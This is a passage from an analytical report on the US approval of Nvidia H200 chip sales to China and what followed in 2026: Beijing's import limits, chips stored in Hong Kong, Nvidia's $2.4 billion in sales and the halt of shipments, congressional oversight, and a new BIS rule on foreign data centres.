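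McGuire's estimates suggest that limited manufacturing capacity held Huawei back more than a lack of motivation did. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* quotes his deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even at that output, he found, the gap with Nvidia would widen. If so, China could not close the gap alone, and importing chips was its quickest way to narrow it.

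The approved quantities were large relative to Chinese production. If an H200 has two to three times the computing performance of the best Chinese accelerator, as Chiou estimated, the 579,868 approved Nvidia chips would match 1.2 to 1.7 million Chinese ones, well over half of McGuire's generous figure for Huawei's total 2026 output. The 2 million chips in the December reports would have matched 4 to 6 million. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" beside the whole market. That fairly describes their effect on Nvidia, but it understates how much they could have added to China's supply.

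Beijing's behaviour gives Sacks some support. Lutnick told the Senate in April that the Chinese government was not letting companies buy the chips because it wanted their investment to go to domestic industry. A government would have little reason to shield its chipmakers from a product that didn't threaten them. But the chips can't discourage Huawei if Beijing keeps them out, so the policy depended on Chinese cooperation that Washington could not compel.

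### Could anyone enforce the conditions?

Meeks argued in January that the government could not count on being able to keep the chips from bad actors. He pointed to a network that, according to the Justice Department, had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026).

Later disclosures strengthened his case. The records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company caught up in a scandal over chip smuggling, list contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware worth US$13.3 billion, or 16.7 billion Singapore dollars, some of them with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that the company kept importing Nvidia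 chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

Megaspeed operated outside the H200 licensing scheme, and a contract doesn't show where a chip ended up, so none of this proves that a licensed H200 was diverted. It does suggest that Nvidia had trouble controlling where its chips went, even after it had decided to stop supplying a customer. A defender of licensing could reasonably answer that a legal sale, unlike smuggling, at least comes with a named buyer, a limit and a security plan, though that argument depends on the named buyer being real.

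Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s. The small volume limited the possible damage up to then, but left open whether the safeguards would work at larger volumes. Chinese companies could also lease Nvidia computing power in third countries without an H200 licence until 16 November, when BIS closed this gap with an interim rule against such leasing.

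### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On 19 December 2025, before the approvals, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would require the administration to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, and lawmakers would then have 30 days to block a sale. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20.

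The model is the procedure for foreign arms sales, under which Congress can stop a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto it, so opponents usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the committee's text would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years. The margin was surprising because few Republicans had openly criticised Trump's decision. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) had cited two sources who said the public support hid growing private unease.

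In *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms as Senate Advances Bill*, Nair described the bill as advancing in the Senate in July, but there is no confirmed vote by either full chamber, and the bill's status in December 2026 is uncertain.

Lawmakers also used their existing powers. In July, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced Warren's formal demand for records on how the administration was enforcing the chip controls. In November, Mast's committee used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to publish the licence data. The day before, the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, announced that Lutnick and Jensen Huang, who had by then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, had agreed to testify.

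## Beijing's response, the changes in production and the end of sales

A US licence allowed Nvidia to send H200s to China, but the Chinese government could still block them. For most of 2026 it let in few or none, and Nvidia changed its production plans at least twice while waiting.

### Beijing weighs the H200 against its own chipmakers

Chinese officials began discussing the H200 within days of Trump's announcement. One proposal, which Reuters reported on 12 December 2025, would have required companies buying H200s to also buy chips from Huawei or other Chinese makers in a set ratio.

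The proposal reflected a conflict between two of Beijing's aims. China's AI companies needed the H200 to train better models, but its chipmakers needed those companies as customers, both to fund their next designs and to give programmers a reason to write software for their chips. If companies could choose freely, many would buy the faster American chip.

Beijing never published a decision, so almost everything known about its policy comes from anonymous accounts, which differed over the course of January. In mid-January, Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, and that the government had told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By 23 January, regulators had cleared three large companies to discuss quantities with Nvidia. At the end of the month, Reuters' sources said that Beijing had approved the purchase of more than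 400,000 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with conditions still to be settled.

These accounts are compatible if Beijing had banned imports in general and was negotiating exceptions. But on 24 February a US official said that none of the chips had been sold to China. The next day Nvidia announced its first US licence, for a small quantity, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether Beijing would allow even those imports.

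Nvidia also did not know "whether any imports will be allowed into China", it wrote in the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual report, and it had earned nothing under the H200 programme. Nvidia would probably have known if its three biggest Chinese customers held usable import permits, so the January approvals were most likely provisional.

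### A halt and a restart in March

On 5 March, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its new platform combining Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs. Twelve days later, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia was restarting H200 manufacturing. Neither the newspaper nor Huang said how many chips were involved.

Moving capacity from the H200 to Rubin could mean converting production lines from a 4-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one, which takes time and reduces TSMC's output during the conversion.

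Nvidia could also have moved capacity without changing any equipment, by giving up some of the 4-nanometre wafers it had booked in exchange for more 3-nanometre wafers from lines already running. TSMC would then have offered the freed 4-nanometre lines to another customer or used them for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia would also have had to change its packaging and memory orders.

The second explanation fits the dates much better. Twelve days is too short to convert a production line and convert it back, so the halt and the restart were probably changes to Nvidia's orders and plans. Those changes would also have taken a long time to affect supply. Nvidia warned in its annual report that manufacturing lead times had exceeded twelve months for some products, and that it sometimes placed component orders it could not cancel. Even if Nvidia restarted production in March, few of the new chips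 are likely to have been ready before the summer.

### From the May summit to the first deliveries

Trump and Xi met again in May, but the summit did not settle whether Beijing would allow the chips in. By then the United States had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies. Every purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS still described exports to China as "minimal".

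That month, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, a tenth of the reported orders. For inference, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

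This was a more precise way to protect domestic chipmakers than the ratio proposed in December. A limited number of H200s for training would help AI developers without taking much business from Huawei. Beijing largely reserved inference, where domestic chips were more competitive, for Chinese chipmakers.

The first substantial deliveries followed in August. Two people told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the previous weeks, according to a summary of the report by Tom's Hardware. The chips entered under individual import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their remaining allowance outside the mainland and directed them towards Hong Kong.

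Hong Kong is part of China but is a separate customs territory. H200s there could serve Chinese companies over a network while mainland data centres kept buying domestic processors. But the city was a poor place for them because it lacked the electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need up to 350 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment.

### 75,000 chips each, or 100,000

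The Financial Times reported that the United States allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, whereas Quartz had reported 75,000. The House committee's licence records, which run to 11 May, fit the lower figure.

The figure of 100,000 could have been right by August, because BIS kept approving licences after May. It could also be a rounded average from someone who had not seen the licences. No published document supports it, so 75,000 is the better figure for the licences BIS had issued by May. The limit after that is uncertain.

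The difference had little practical effect because Beijing's restrictions had kept ByteDance and Tencent to about 10,000 chips each, far below either limit.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Several major internet companies had by then received about 10,000 each, according to one person cited in the same Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne. Small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

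Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. In December 2025, Nvidia's price for an eight-chip module had been 1.5 million yuan, though a complete server includes other parts. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allowed. Those orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, and Beijing could block them in the same way.

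The figure of 600,000 chips is open to doubt. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Chips shipped there under the January rule would first have had to pass through a US laboratory and incur the 25% duty. At a customs value of $27,000 each, the duty on 600,000 chips would be about $4 billion, which someone would have had to pay before knowing whether Beijing would admit them. Reuters' sources did not say who owned the chips or how they had reached Hong Kong.

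### Did Nvidia make more H200s?

Nvidia does not normally publish inventory or purchase commitments for individual chips, and the only chip-specific charge for these that it named in its annual report was for the H20. That charge was $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion Nvidia had first expected. It shows how much Nvidia could lose on chips made for China that it could not sell.

A similar write-down for the H200 would probably have shown up in Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products. Excluding certain items, Nvidia reported a margin of 75.0% in each of the first two quarters of its 2027 financial year, which began in late January 2026, and 74.9% in the third. A charge of $4.5 billion would have cut the third-quarter margin by almost four percentage points, so a write-down of that size is very unlikely.

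Nvidia expected its margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to a summary of its November earnings call in AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. But it forecast only 72–73% for the year after that, so most of the fall doesn't appear to come from a one-off charge. Nvidia also had other possible customers for the H200. Its managers said on the call that some rental contracts for Hopper GPUs had renewed at up to twice their original price.

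The reported stocks give better clues about production:

| When reported | Reported quantity of H200s |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 700,000 in Nvidia's stock, including about 100,000 GH200s |
| August 2026 | About 500,000 held by Nvidia, built largely for Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | About 600,000 stored in Hong Kong |

Nvidia could have supplied almost all the chips in these reports from the stock it held when it approached TSMC. If it had sold about 90,000 to China by late October, and none of those were among the 600,000 in Hong Kong, the total would be 690,000. That is just under the December stock if the GH200s are counted, and about 90,000 over it if they are not. Nvidia may therefore have made some new H200s for China, and Huang had said in January that the chip was in mass production. But these numbers are not evidence that Nvidia made anywhere near the 1.3 million needed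 to fill all the reported orders.

The comparison is rough because all three figures come from anonymous sources and Nvidia could have sold some of its stock to customers elsewhere while replacing it with new chips.

### The $2.4 billion in sales

On 17 November, Nvidia reported its earnings for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, the finance chief who had become interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China that quarter, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue.

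At the $27,000 price reported in December, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, or roughly 4% of the 2 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. Nvidia did not give a number of chips or a price, so this is an estimate. If it had raised the price by 25% to recover the tariff, the total would be about 71,000. "Hopper data-centre products" is also a wider category than the H200, so the $2.4 billion could include other chips or equipment.

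The estimate is larger than the known deliveries. If "several" internet companies means four or five, they had received 40,000 to 50,000 chips in total. The rest may have gone to smaller buyers, or to Chinese companies that kept them in Hong Kong. Most of the 600,000 chips stored there can't have counted as sales by late October, because all 600,000 would have brought in $16.2 billion at $27,000 each.

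In August, Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, noted that the company had kept China out of its forecast even after the first chips had shipped. Nvidia beat the forecast by $7.8 billion, about 30% of which came from China.

### What Kress said, and what reporters inferred

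Kress also said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that its new forecast included no licensed Hopper products, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

The new information was that shipments to China had stopped. Leaving China out of the forecast would have meant little by itself, because Nvidia had done the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion of chips there.

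CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) described the halt as coming amid greater scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China.

Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee's chairman, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Deccan Chronicle. His remark is consistent with a decision to avoid controversy, but he was speaking generally and did not give that as the reason for the halt.

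Beijing's import limits are a simpler explanation for the end of sales. If 600,000 chips were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang's departure may have made it easier for Nvidia to end the sales, but Beijing had been turning away most of the chips long before the scandal.

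### The rule on foreign data centres

Reporters also pointed to a new US rule, which BIS announced on 15 November, filed the next day and put into force on 19 November. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

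Before the new rule, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. Now a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million across all the chips that serve such customers, and 758 H200s would exceed it.

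Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the rule harder to avoid:

- Data centres that are networked to work as one count together, so an operator can't escape the threshold by splitting its chips between buildings.
- The rule applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after it has received the chips.
- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying companies based in the United States.

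The rule did not cancel Nvidia's H200 licences, so it can't by itself explain why shipments to China stopped. Nvidia's managers said on 17 November that they were still assessing the rule's effects. The halt had already begun by then, so the rule is unlikely to have caused it. It may have made Nvidia more cautious about China in general.

The rule put far more revenue at risk than the H200 sales were worth. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Sales of Hopper products to China at $2.4 billion a quarter would have totalled $9.6 billion over a year, about 22% of Jefferies' lower figure.

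The rule also changed Beijing's choices. Refusing the H200 did Chinese companies less harm when they could rent newer American chips abroad. Without that option, they would need more computing power at home, from Chinese chips or the H200s in Hong Kong. China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November by warning of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

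By early December, Nvidia had not announced any new H200 shipments to China. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold had until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.
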